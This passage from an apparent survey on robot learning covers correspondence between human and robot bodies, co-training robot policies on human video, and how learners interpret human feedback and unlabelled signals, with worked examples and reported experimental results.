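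The same argument applies to any *symmetry* $\rho$ of the learner's domain, meaning a relabelling of states and actions that leaves unchanged everything the method compares. If $G$ is a solution, then applying $\rho$ and then $G$ is an equally good solution, so the data determine the mapping only up to that symmetry. More random walks in the corridor would not help, because each walk is as likely as its mirror image.

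Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the two domains have the same structure, minimising their method's objective finds an optimal policy only up to an *isometry*, a transformation that preserves distances. This ambiguity appeared in their experiments, where a simulated two-legged walker learned from one demonstration by a running cheetah and moved forward or backward depending on the random numbers at the start of training. They suggest running the method several times to find a good policy, but picking out the policy that moves in the right direction then requires a person's judgement or a reward.

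In the corridor, one well-chosen paired example is enough to identify the mapping. If the learner's square 2 is paired with the teacher's square 2, the direct mapping has an error of 0 and the mirror mapping an error of 4. Pairing the two middle squares would not distinguish the mappings, because the mirror mapping also leaves the middle in place. A square room has eight symmetries, counting rotations and reflections, and one pair of matching corners still leaves two of them possible.

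A few pairs can therefore be more useful than a lot of unpaired data. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to Gromov-Wasserstein matching for use when some anchor pairs are available.

Shared tasks can also break a symmetry. Kim and colleagues note that each further task tends to leave fewer mappings that fit them all. If the teacher and the robot have both demonstrated walking to the socket on the right, the mirror mapping turns the robot's walk into a walk to the left, which doesn't match the teacher's. Demonstrations of walking to the middle wouldn't rule out the mirror mapping, because they look the same when mirrored.

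Real corridors are rarely so symmetrical. One end may have a window, and a method that compares how the two ends look can use it to tell them apart. But some ambiguities come from the teacher's intention, and no detail of the room can resolve them. For example, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn ask which arm to raise in reply to someone facing you. A learner that has to guess whether an unfamiliar word means "left" or "right" faces much the same problem.

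### When no exact match exists

All this assumes that a correct mapping exists. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, object that there may be no strict correspondence between two agents. In their example, a robot arm with seven joints puts a book on a shelf, sometimes by reaching over a stack of books and sometimes by going around it. An arm with three joints can only go over the stack. If it follows a demonstration of going around as closely as it can, it may hit the books.

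Kim and colleagues concede part of this. In their theory, a person's extra joints don't matter if the task doesn't need them, because several human states can then map to one robot state. If the task needs every joint the person has, no meaningful correspondence exists, and the robot can't do the task anyway. Their method still found useful approximate mappings in cases outside the theory. It matched neighbouring joints between a simulated four-link snake and a three-link one, and preserved the rhythm of the wriggle.

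Cao and colleagues give less weight to demonstrations that the learner cannot follow. The learner first trains a policy whose only aim is to stay close to each demonstration. If $s_t$ is the state it reaches at step $t$ and $s_t^d$ is the demonstrated state, the demonstration $\xi$ gets the weight

$$w(\xi)=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\sum_t\gamma^t\lVert s_t-s_t^d\rVert-C}{\sigma}\right).$$

The constant $C$ is the best total that any demonstration achieved, so that demonstration gets a weight of 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as totals get worse. The discount $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less, because a learner that leaves the path early tends to drift further from it.

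Suppose the learner follows three demonstrations with discounted errors of 0, 0.1 and 1, and $\sigma=0.2$. Their weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.007, so about 62% of the training examples come from the first demonstration, 38% from the second and less than 1% from the third. A slightly infeasible demonstration still contributes, whereas a yes-or-no test would discard it. Hand2Robot's rule is closer to a yes-or-no test because it discards a demonstration if more than a fifth of the poses are out of the gripper's reach.

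In four simulated environments and on a real arm, policies trained with these weights earned more reward than those of earlier methods. The method still needs a correspondence, because it subtracts the teacher's state from the learner's and so both must already use the same description of states. It allows for differences in how the two agents move, but someone has to supply the mapping from a hand to a gripper.

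The weights also depend on how finely the method compares behaviour. The three-jointed arm cannot carry the book around the stack, so demonstrations that do this get almost no weight, even though they end with the book in the right place. A method that compared only the final states could have used all of them. If every teacher went around the stack, the filter would have no good demonstration to weight highly, even though the arm could move the book over the top.

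## Training on human and robot data together

Most of the methods so far include a separate step that links human behaviour to robot behaviour. For example, BATCH pairs human and robot video frames, and latent action models learn codes meant to represent the actions of both a hand and a gripper. Some researchers now argue that a model trained on enough varied robot data doesn't need this step. Such a model has already learned to handle different scenes, tasks and bodies, so developers could add human video to its training data as if it came from another robot.

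### A person as one more robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this idea at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5. They *co-trained* π0.5, meaning they trained it on human and robot demonstrations together, with the same objectives for both. They did not add an objective to make human and robot features more alike, or edit the videos to replace hands with grippers.

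The people wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software tracked their hands and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a position and orientation for each hand, which corresponded to the robot's gripper pose. An action was a series of future poses measured relative to the current one, so a hand and a gripper that both move 10 cm forward get the same label, however different their arms are. The team left the label for gripper opening out of the human data because it is hard to estimate how far open a hand is while it handles an object, so the model had to learn when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

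Each of four tests involved something that appeared only in the human demonstrations. The fine-tuning mixture was half human data and half robot data from the most similar task. The team collected five hours of human demonstrations for egg sorting and three hours for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Covered only by human data | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
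| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in two cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of trials in which the robot finished the task, the third gives the score for objects put in the right bin, and the last gives sorting accuracy. Without human data, the robot could pack eggs but chose between the two cartons at random, so its 57% sorting accuracy is close to chance.

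Each result comes from 20 to 40 trials. The dresser gain is about 1.7 standard errors if each policy had 20 trials and 2.4 if it had 40, so it could be partly luck. But all four tasks improved, which would be unlikely if human data made no difference.

The team then repeated the tests on models with different amounts of robot pretraining: a vision-language model with none (0%), models trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and a model that had also trained on other kinds of robot. Human data gave no benefit at 0% or 25%. On the dresser task, it didn't help at 50% either and may have worsened performance. The gains were large from 75% upwards, and even larger for the model that had also trained on other robots.

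The egg-sorting results are the clearest evidence that pretraining helped the model use human data, and didn't just make it more skilled. As pretraining became more varied, the score kept rising with human data but soon levelled off without it. However, the size and variety of the pretraining data grew together, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining gives the model features that do not depend on whose body produced the data. They plotted the model's internal features for human and robot data using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups, but they overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since pretraining could have increased the overlap and improved transfer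 separately.

Human data was nearly as useful as new data from the target robot on the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing the table, the target robot's data was better, at 65% against 25%. The 25% is hard to reconcile with the 63% in the main test, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The team also collected 400 table-clearing demonstrations on a different robot arm. Like the human data, these helped but did not match data from the target robot. This similarity is the most direct support for treating human data as data from another robot.

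### The correspondence that people still supplied

The training had no separate alignment step, but people had already done much of the aligning. They had chosen a palm and two fingers as the counterpart of a gripper, so the model did not have to discover this embodiment mapping. They had also used wrist cameras to give the human recordings views like the robot's. The cameras improved transfer for the dresser and the table but made little difference for the spices and eggs.

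Annotators also described what each arm was doing, in the same form as for the robot data. In the two tasks that involved moving around a home, π0.5 first predicted a short subtask in words and then the movements to carry it out. Using human data for both stages worked better than using it for only one. When only subtask prediction used human data, the robot sometimes picked up a bottle that was already in place when given the subtask "pick up the spice bottle". When only movement prediction used it, the model kept predicting that subtask long after the robot had picked up a bottle.

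The demonstrators repeated one task at a time and kept their hands in view, much as robot operators do. The researchers wanted the human and robot data to differ only in appearance and body. The team also paired each human task with a robot task.

The pretraining included data from the target robot, so the model could already control it. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the one under test: after varied pretraining on a robot, a model can learn new places, objects and goals from human demonstrations that people have converted to the robot's format.

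### Everyday video

People cooking at home do not move like robot operators. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, argue that a fully shared mapping fails on such recordings. Suppose an encoder $f$ turns a human image $o_H$ and a robot image $o_R$ of the same scene into the same code. A shared decoder $g$ that gives one answer per code must then produce the same action for both:

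$$f(o_H)=f(o_R)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(o_H))=g(f(o_R)).$$

Suppose a person reaching for a mug moves her hand 30 cm in the next second, while the robot should move its gripper 10 cm. If the decoder's input doesn't indicate which body it is controlling, and the training data has equal numbers of human and robot examples, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 20 cm, which is wrong for both. The two identical doors caused the same kind of averaging, but the missing information there was different.

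To test the argument, the team used 532 cooking videos containing about 28 hours of usable right-hand movement. A head camera and four or five outside cameras recorded each scene, and software combined their views to locate the hand accurately. A single robot arm performed six tasks, including stacking bowls, putting a book on a shelf and pouring beads. The team recorded 50 robot demonstrations in each of up to ten training environments per task, then tested each policy 60 times per task with new objects and backgrounds. The study took 3,480 trials on the real robot.

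Their remedy passes human and robot data through the same image encoder and attention layers, but gives each its own small networks for encoding and decoding actions. The policy keeps the features of every image patch, because compressing them into a single summary leaves less room to treat the two bodies differently. Training draws equally from the human and robot data, which gives the smaller robot set more influence than it would have if sampled in proportion to its size.

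| Training environments per task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

Human video helped less as robot data increased. With ten environments, it slightly lowered the success rate on two of the six tasks, stacking bowls and turning a mug upright, but the differences were only a few trials and could be due to chance.

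With three environments, a version that shared the action encoders and decoders succeeded only 17.5% of the time, and one that summarised the image in a single vector succeeded 14.7% of the time. Both rates are close to the 12.0% from training on robot data alone. Li and colleagues also tried an existing method that explicitly aligns human and robot features when their actions are similar. It succeeded only 16.6% of the time, probably because the human and robot movements differed too much to compare reliably.

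Even with separate decoders, training needed good recordings. Success fell to 24.7% when the team estimated hand positions from the head camera alone. These estimates were off by about 19 cm on average, mostly because the software got the position of the whole hand wrong. In a test on picking up a spatula, human video gave no benefit when objects appeared at very different sizes in the human and robot images.

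### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies seem to recommend opposite designs, but they tested different conditions. In Li and colleagues' network, only the image encoder was pretrained. The network had never trained on other robot tasks, so it most resembles the 0% condition in Kareer and colleagues' experiment, where human data did not help either. Li and colleagues show that separate encoders and decoders can make human video useful without robot pretraining, but not that a well-pretrained model needs them.

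Their argument also applies only if the code contains no information about whose body is involved. A shared network's code may still contain it, because the image shows either a hand or a gripper. The t-SNE plots show human and robot features overlapping, but the features can still differ enough for the model to produce different movements.

Kareer and colleagues did not test video of people going about their daily lives, which they leave to future work. Their demonstrators had already removed much of the difference between human and robot movement that causes the correspondence problem. The deciding experiment would take a model pretrained on varied robot data and co-train it on everyday video, once with shared action decoders and once with separate ones.

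### Tests with more data

*Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (Astribot Team, 2026) presents an intermediate approach in a robot model called Lumo-2. Before the main training, the team aligns the parts of the model in stages, first linking codes for robot actions to codes for visual change, then linking the actions to images and language. After that, the team adds human demonstrations with no special method for transfer.

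They tried two kinds of human data. One came from a headset that tracked hands. Software converted the hand poses into robot poses, and the distance between thumb and index finger into a gripper opening. The other was video from three viewpoints with no action labels, which the model used only to learn how scenes change. Both improved the robot's success at picking up and placing objects missing from its own training data. The video result suggests that human data can help without any action mapping. But they did not repeat these transfer tests without the earlier alignment, so it's unclear how much the transfer depended on it.

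*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. The team compared a vision-language-action model with a *world-action model*, which predicts future video as well as actions. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicted wrist position fell by 20.2% for the vision-language-action model and 18.8% for the world-action model. Wrist rotation and fingertip positions did not improve consistently. The team suspects that tracking errors hide small movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

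After further training on a simulated robot, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. With 240 trials per policy, either rise could be due to chance, though both models improved.

Yuan and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation that transfer comes from shared features. As human data increased, human and robot features moved closer together in the vision-language-action model but not in the world-action model. The world-action model still improved, and it had the lower error. Converging features may help some models, but transfer doesn't seem to require them.

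Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Open-HumanWAM*. They added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, and average success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5% without any training on those tasks. Much of the human video came from the internet, which suggests that co-training can benefit from recordings that weren't made for robots.

Even at this scale, the team converted every human recording into a shared format, with standard axes for the camera and wrist and a gripper opening based on the distance between thumb and index finger. In a smaller experiment, they pretrained one model on 1,000 hours of human data with standard axes and another on the same data with each source's original axes, then trained both on the same simulated robot demonstrations. The model with standard axes succeeded 52.2% of the time in scenes with new backgrounds,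 compared with 43.2% for the other. Under wider changes to the scene, the success rates were 26.4% and 18.0%. Part of this gain comes from making the human datasets consistent with one another, so it doesn't measure only the gap between people and robots.

Hand-motion labels mattered more. At one point in training, a model that had learned only to predict video succeeded 13.0% of the time with new backgrounds, compared with 34.8% for a model that had also learned to predict hand movements for half of the same video. More human data does keep helping. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) also reports gains from every increase in human data from zero to 7,831 hours, with robot data held fixed, but those recordings again included hand movements retargeted to a robot.

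### What remains on a new robot

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work needed to run a shared model on a particular robot. Someone has to calibrate the cameras and make sure the robot's controller carries out the model's commands as intended. If the controller responds at a different speed or scale, the same command can produce a different movement. A gripper with a different shape or material can let an object slip even when it reaches the right place. The robot also needs a way to stop safely and recover when something goes wrong.

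Three researchers sorted 21 methods or groups of methods by where most of the remaining work lay, and placed none under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues stress that this does not mean the problem is solved, and conclude that safety and recovery have not yet become a central subject of research on these models.

The sorting is weak evidence on its own. All three researchers agreed on only 10 of the 21 placements, and their agreement score was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about whether the main work was calibration or contact. Each method also received only one category, so a method that still needed calibration could be placed under calibration even if its robot had no way to recover from dropping a cup.

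For seven of nine groups of systems, the survey could not find published information on how often people had stopped the robot, stepped in or helped it recover. For three groups, it could not find enough detail about calibration and set-up. Interventions matter because a robot that succeeds in 80% of trials while an engineer resets it after every mistake is much less useful than one that reaches 80% alone, even though their success rates are the same.

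Domae and colleagues propose a report card that lists the data collected on the target robot, the parts of the model that changed, the calibration, the human interventions and the causes of failure. They also propose an *Embodiment Adaptation Curve*, which plots performance against one measure of the work done on the target robot, such as the number of demonstrations.

Li and colleagues' results already provide such a curve. Adding human video halved the robot data needed to reach a score of 53.6%, from ten environments (500 demonstrations per task) to five (250 demonstrations). A fair curve for Kareer and colleagues' policies would also have to count the pretraining data from the target robot, because the human demonstrations didn't help without it.

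## Learning what feedback and unlabelled signals mean

Co-training depends on people carrying out tasks, but a teacher can also watch the robot work and say "good" or "bad". The designer may have programmed the robot to store these words as +1 and −1, but that doesn't settle what the numbers measure. They could be rewards to collect, the long-run value of an action, or a judgment of whether the action was right.

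### Three meanings of "good"

Suppose a robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, reaches state $s'$ and receives feedback $f$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the *action value*, the robot's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from taking $a$ in $s$. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of each update.

If "good" is a reward, $f$ takes the place of the reward in a standard reinforcement learning rule:

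$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[f+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The term with $\gamma$ adds the praise the robot expects later, so an action that gets no immediate praise can still have a high value if it leads to praise.

If "good" states the value of the action, the teacher has already allowed for the consequences, and the robot shouldn't add them again. This amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0:

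$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[f-Q(s,a)\big].$$

TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the teacher's feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

If "good" is a comment on the policy, the robot needs no values at all. It can make the action more probable by changing the policy's parameters $w$ directly:

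$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha f\,\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(s,a).$$

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, also treat feedback as a label on the policy, but they use Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher's labels are correct with probability $C$, and $\Delta$ is the number of times she has called an action good minus the number of times she has called it bad. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

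$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C=0.8$, three "goods" and one "bad" for a left turn give a probability of 0.94. The method then multiplies this by the policy the robot has learned from the task's own reward. If that policy gives the left turn a probability of 0.3, and the only alternative is a right turn, the combined probability of turning left is 0.87.

Najar and Chetouani report that this method outperformed three others for combining feedback with a programmed reward. The others added predicted feedback to the reward, added it to the action values when choosing an action, or used it alone to choose some actions. The comparison used simulated teachers, so it is better evidence about the arithmetic of combining feedback and reward than about how people give feedback.

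### Circling for praise

Treating praise as a reward can teach a robot to avoid finishing its task. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of an owner who wants her dog to walk along a path and into the house, and gives it a biscuit for every step towards the door. A dog that only wants biscuits does best by walking back and forth on the path instead of going inside.

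Say that each step towards the door earns 1, a step back earns 0, and the lesson ends when the dog goes in. From the last square of the path, going in earns 1. Stepping back and forth for ever earns

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is about 50 when $\gamma=0.99$ and exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. The owner could prevent this by scolding each backward step as strongly as she rewards a forward one, or by giving a biscuit only at the door.

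*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls this the positive circuits problem and shows that people easily cause it. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative feedback, even though some were training agents that played Tetris very badly. Knox and Stone took the feedback models of 19 of these trainers, who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and used each model as a reward function. At $\gamma=1$, all 19 led to the worst possible performance. The cars failed to reach the top but collected more predicted praise than they did at $\gamma=0$.

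Those people had trained agents that maximized only immediate feedback, so they might have adapted their feedback to a different kind of learner. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train an agent in a small maze, with the discount factor $\gamma$ set to one of five values during training. Agents with $\gamma=0$ reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with $\gamma=0.9$ or 1. Overall, 86.6% of trainers created a circuit with positive total reward.

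The problem largely disappeared when the agent returned to the start after reaching the goal and kept receiving reward. In the dog example, walking the path repeatedly would earn 1 at every step, or 100 in total at $\gamma=0.99$, twice as much as pacing. Agents in this version did well at every tested $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, they also seemed to learn where the goal was and not just which moves led there, which would help if something blocked the usual route. But this required an algorithm that kept the values of all 30 squares up to date. When updates concentrated on squares near the agent, as in many common algorithms, performance fell again.

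Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers mean their feedback as a reward. They asked 39 people to respond to single steps by a virtual dog, on a scale from a mild shock to treats. The responses of 36 people created at least one loop of steps that a reward-seeking dog would keep repeating for the reward, judging by what those participants said dogs prefer. In further experiments, people trained learners that adapted to the feedback, and could teach the whole task to those that treated feedback as evidence about which action was right. Learners that maximised feedback learned to stay on the path but often didn't go into the house, and people didn't respond by giving them less praise along the way.

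Simulated teachers successfully taught the reward-maximising learners by praising them only for reaching the door and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, but people didn't teach that way. People also differed in what they judged. In the experiment with single steps, 15 people judged the dog's action, praising right moves and punishing wrong ones, while another 16 seemed to judge the square it had stepped on, and often praised it for walking along the path in the wrong direction.

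### Feedback that depends on the learner's record

Feedback on an action may also reflect the learner's progress. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog that behaved the same way on its first two walks and then took a safe but roundabout route on the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of the third walk averaged 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden area, −18.3 if it had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

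They propose that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the forbidden route is worth 2, the roundabout route 5 and the best route 8. The roundabout route has an advantage of 3 for a dog that always takes the forbidden one, and −3 for a dog that always takes the best one. This explains why the same step can earn praise early in training and criticism later. Advantage fits the middle group less well, because a dog's usual route has an advantage of about 0, but people gave clearly negative feedback when the dog repeated it.

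Their algorithm, COACH, puts the teacher's feedback into the policy rule above, where a standard method would use an estimate of the advantage. They compared it with TAMER by training a small wheeled robot on five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from earlier lessons.

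TAMER's failures partly came from the way it stores feedback. Suppose that, after many quick presses, it predicts feedback of 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer presses "good" once, which counts as 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the prediction for staying still falls to 3, so the praise makes the robot move forward instead. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. However, the comparison probably favours COACH, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that COACH was designed for, such as tapering off praise.

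In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a worse policy than it should, because it gives early and late steps equal weight even when the task discounts later ones. They add the discount and prove that the new version converges whether consistent feedback expresses a reward, an advantage, or 1 for right and 0 for wrong. However, it may converge to a policy that is only locally best, and the proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that correct actions keep earning 1 forever. The proof therefore doesn't cover a lesson that ends when the learner reaches the door, since the learner can earn more by pacing back and forth than by finishing.

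The learner also has to work out which action the feedback is about. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, and the wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a "good" could arrive 6 to 24 actions late. MacGlashan and colleagues credited the feedback to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which uses COACH with a neural network, used a delay of only one step because each step lasted just over a second.

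A learner must also interpret a teacher's silence. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the teacher gives no feedback. Knox and Stone's maze agents counted silence as feedback of 0, so they rated a previously praised action lower each time the teacher did not comment on it. The choice of interpretation matters because teachers in one test of policy shaping were silent about 30% of the time, and many people praise less as the learner improves.

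### Inferring a gesture's meaning from where it occurs

So far, the learner has at least known that "good" is positive. With an *unlabelled signal*, it knows only that the teacher made a certain gesture or sound. If the signal is an instruction, a learner that already has some idea of what to do in each state can use that as a clue. Najar and Chetouani describe a rule that averages the policy over the states in which signal $i$ occurs:

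$$P(a\mid i)=\sum_s \pi(s,a)\,P(s\mid i).$$

Suppose a teacher waves. Three times out of four she does so in state 1, where the learner's policy favours going left with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise she does so in state 2, where the probability is 0.3. The wave then means "left" with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=0.75.$$

A simpler rule counts the best action in each state once, regardless of how often the teacher waves there. Here it would produce a tie between left, the best action in state 1, and a different action in state 2. The averaging rule takes the frequencies into account, but mistakes in the policy also affect its result. If the learner wrongly favoured right in state 1, it would misread the wave as well.

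### TICS

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, let a robot learn a task and the meaning of gestures at the same time, so that each helps with the other. Their system is called TICS, after its four parts:

1. The task model learns a policy from a programmed reward, from the teacher's right-or-wrong feedback, or from both.
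2. The contingency model counts which gestures occur in which states and remembers the most common one for each, so the teacher needn't repeat herself.
3. The instruction model keeps a separate policy for each gesture. Whenever the task model changes its preference for an action in a state, the instruction model makes the same change for the gesture that belongs to that state.
4. The shaping component compares how sure the two policies are, measured by the gap between the probabilities of their two best actions, and follows the surer one.

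If the wave means "left" with probability 0.75 and "right" with probability 0.25, the gap between the two is 0.5. In a new state where the task policy is split 0.6 to 0.4, its gap is only 0.2, so the robot follows the wave.

A robot has less to learn when states linked to the same gesture share action preferences. Without gestures, a robot with 864 states and nine actions has 7,776 preferences to learn. If the teacher uses nine gestures, the robot needs only 81 preferences for the gestures and one link from each state to a gesture, 945 items in all.

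In a simulated sorting task, learning from right-or-wrong feedback took at most 503 steps without gestures and at most 103 with them, excluding the slowest 1% of sessions. The table gives the same measure for a maze.

| States in which the teacher gestures | Right-or-wrong feedback | Programmed reward | Programmed reward, one best move per square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 3,011 | 3,555 |
| Half | 113 | 67,000 | 19,000 |
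| None | 393 | 25,000 | 24,000 |

When the robot learned from a programmed reward, gestures in half the states made learning much slower than no gestures at all. Many squares had two equally good moves, so the robot might have settled on going up where the teacher was pointing right, and learned that pointing right means "up". The problem disappeared in a maze with only one best move per square. It also disappeared in the original maze when the teacher could say a move was wrong, because her feedback pushed the robot towards her preferred route.

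Gestures still helped in the maze when 30% of them were random, but when 50% were random, learning was slower than with no gestures. Najar and colleagues also tested TICS on a real two-armed robot that sorted objects, with the first author as teacher. In the more complex version of the task, the robot learned within 24 minutes with gestures, but hadn't fully learned after an hour without them. They ran only four sessions per condition, and the teacher knew the system well. He had also agreed to use one gesture per action, from a set the robot could already recognise, and a screen on the robot's head showed the gesture it had linked to each state.

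### Inferring the task and the signals together

TICS relies on a reward or on feedback whose meaning the robot already knows. In 2013, Jonathan Grizou, Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer showed that a robot can learn without either if it has a list of possible tasks and can plan how to do each one. According to Najar and Chetouani, the robot in the 2013 work learned both the task and the meaning of a teacher's spoken words by looking for the combination that best fitted everything it had heard.

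Suppose a robot in the middle of a room knows that its teacher wants it at either the north wall or the east wall. After each move, she says "ba" or "du". One word means "correct" and the other "wrong", and she uses the intended word 90% of the time. The robot goes north and hears "ba", then goes east, south and west and hears "du" each time.

| Task | Meaning of "ba" | Words that fit | Likelihood |
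|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | Correct | 4 of 4 | $0.9^4=0.656$ |
| Go north | Wrong | 0 of 4 | $0.1^4=0.0001$ |
| Go east | Correct | 2 of 4 | $0.9^2\times0.1^2=0.0081$ |
| Go east | Wrong | 2 of 4 | $0.9^2\times0.1^2=0.0081$ |

If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of about 98%. If the task were to go east, "du" would have followed one correct move and two wrong ones, so neither meaning would fit all three uses. The robot has therefore learned both the task and the vocabulary from four unexplained words.

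In 2014, Grizou, Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues applied this to brain signals. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a change in a person's electrical brain activity when they see an agent make a mistake. The signal varies from person to person, so systems that use it normally need a calibration session in which the person watches moves already labelled as right or wrong. The team instead labelled the moves separately for each possible target, according to whether they would be right or wrong if that were the true one. Only the labels for the true target should divide the brain signals into two distinct groups. Four people guided an agent to a target in a virtual world without calibration.

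The method requires that the real task be on the list and that the teacher judge moves as the planner does. A teacher who praises any step onto the path, as some of Ho and colleagues' participants did, would mislead it. Najar and colleagues add that the speech experiment's published robustness tests covered mistaken feedback but not mistaken instructions.

### Two explanations that fit every signal

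Sometimes two combinations of task and signal meaning fit the teacher's signals equally well. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher has two buttons, A and B, and presses one for a correct move and the other for a wrong one.

| Robot's action, between the ends | Goal right, A means "correct" | Goal left, A means "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | A | A |
| Move left | B | B |
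| Stand still | B | A |

The two hypotheses predict the same button for every move, so the robot would still give each a 50% probability however long it walked up and down. A wrong guess would also be hard to notice. If the goal is on the right but the robot believes the second hypothesis, it walks left and takes each press of B as praise, when the teacher is telling it to turn round. Unpaired imitation has a similar problem with mirror images.

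Standing still separates the hypotheses because it is wrong under both, so the button the teacher presses must be the one for "wrong". If she presses the intended button 90% of the time, one B raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, and a second B raises it to about 99%. The robot has to stand still between the ends, because at the right-hand end standing still is correct if the goal is there and wrong if it isn't, and both hypotheses predict A again. An action that is correct under both hypotheses, such as leaving a side room to enter the corridor, would work equally well.

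A learner therefore benefits from actions that test what a signal means, even if they don't advance the task. Grizou and colleagues' brain-signal system encouraged such actions by giving its planner a bonus for going where the remaining hypotheses disagreed.

### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-grounded learning*, which Tengyang Xie, John Langford and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't need a list of tasks. The learner sees a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives feedback $y$, which could be a facial expression or any other signal. A hidden reward $r$ is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it wasn't. The learner has to find a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$ that turns feedback into an estimate of the reward.

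The method assumes that feedback depends only on the hidden reward:

$$P(y\mid x,a,r)=P(y\mid r).$$

It also assumes that some known policy, such as acting at random, is usually wrong. The learner then looks for the policy and decoder that do best compared with this bad policy:

$$\max_{\pi,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\psi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\psi(y)].$$

In one experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. The feedback was also a picture of a digit, a 1 if the answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong, but the learner wasn't told which picture meant success. If it takes the 1 as success, a perfect policy scores 1 and random guessing among the ten digits scores 0.1, a difference of 0.9. If it takes the 0 as success, a policy that is always wrong scores 1, but random guessing scores 0.9, a difference of only 0.1. The learner selects the interpretation with the larger difference,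 which is the correct one.

With two possible actions, random guessing is right half the time and both decoders give a difference of 0.5. This is another form of the tie between the two buttons. Adding a third action that is always wrong breaks this tie too, because the differences become 0.67 and 0.33.

The independence assumption rules out false rewards that the learner could produce at will. Suppose a camera watches the teacher's face, and one of a robot arm's ten actions casts a shadow on the face. If the decoder treats a dark image as success and the policy always casts the shadow, they score 1, as high as the correct decoder and policy, while random actions score 0.1. In 2022, Xie and colleagues published a version that lets feedback depend on the action too, provided that the context affects feedback only through whether the action is right. This version could in principle learn to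 discount the shadow, because the shadow appears whether or not the action is right.

Human teachers can break the assumption in ways that are harder to correct. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, teachers gave the same first step of a roundabout route either mild praise or clear disapproval, depending on how the dog had walked before. A decoder that expects one kind of feedback for right actions and another for wrong ones would have to treat that step as both right and wrong.

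## Turning verbal advice into behaviour

A robot can understand advice without knowing how to act on it. In the card game Hearts, for example, a beginner can understand the advice "avoid taking points" without knowing which card to play. Researchers call the step from understanding advice to acting on it *operationalisation*. In *Operationalizing Heuristics*, Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979) define it as turning expressions that are well defined but not executable into ones a program can carry out.

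### From the Advice Taker to five steps

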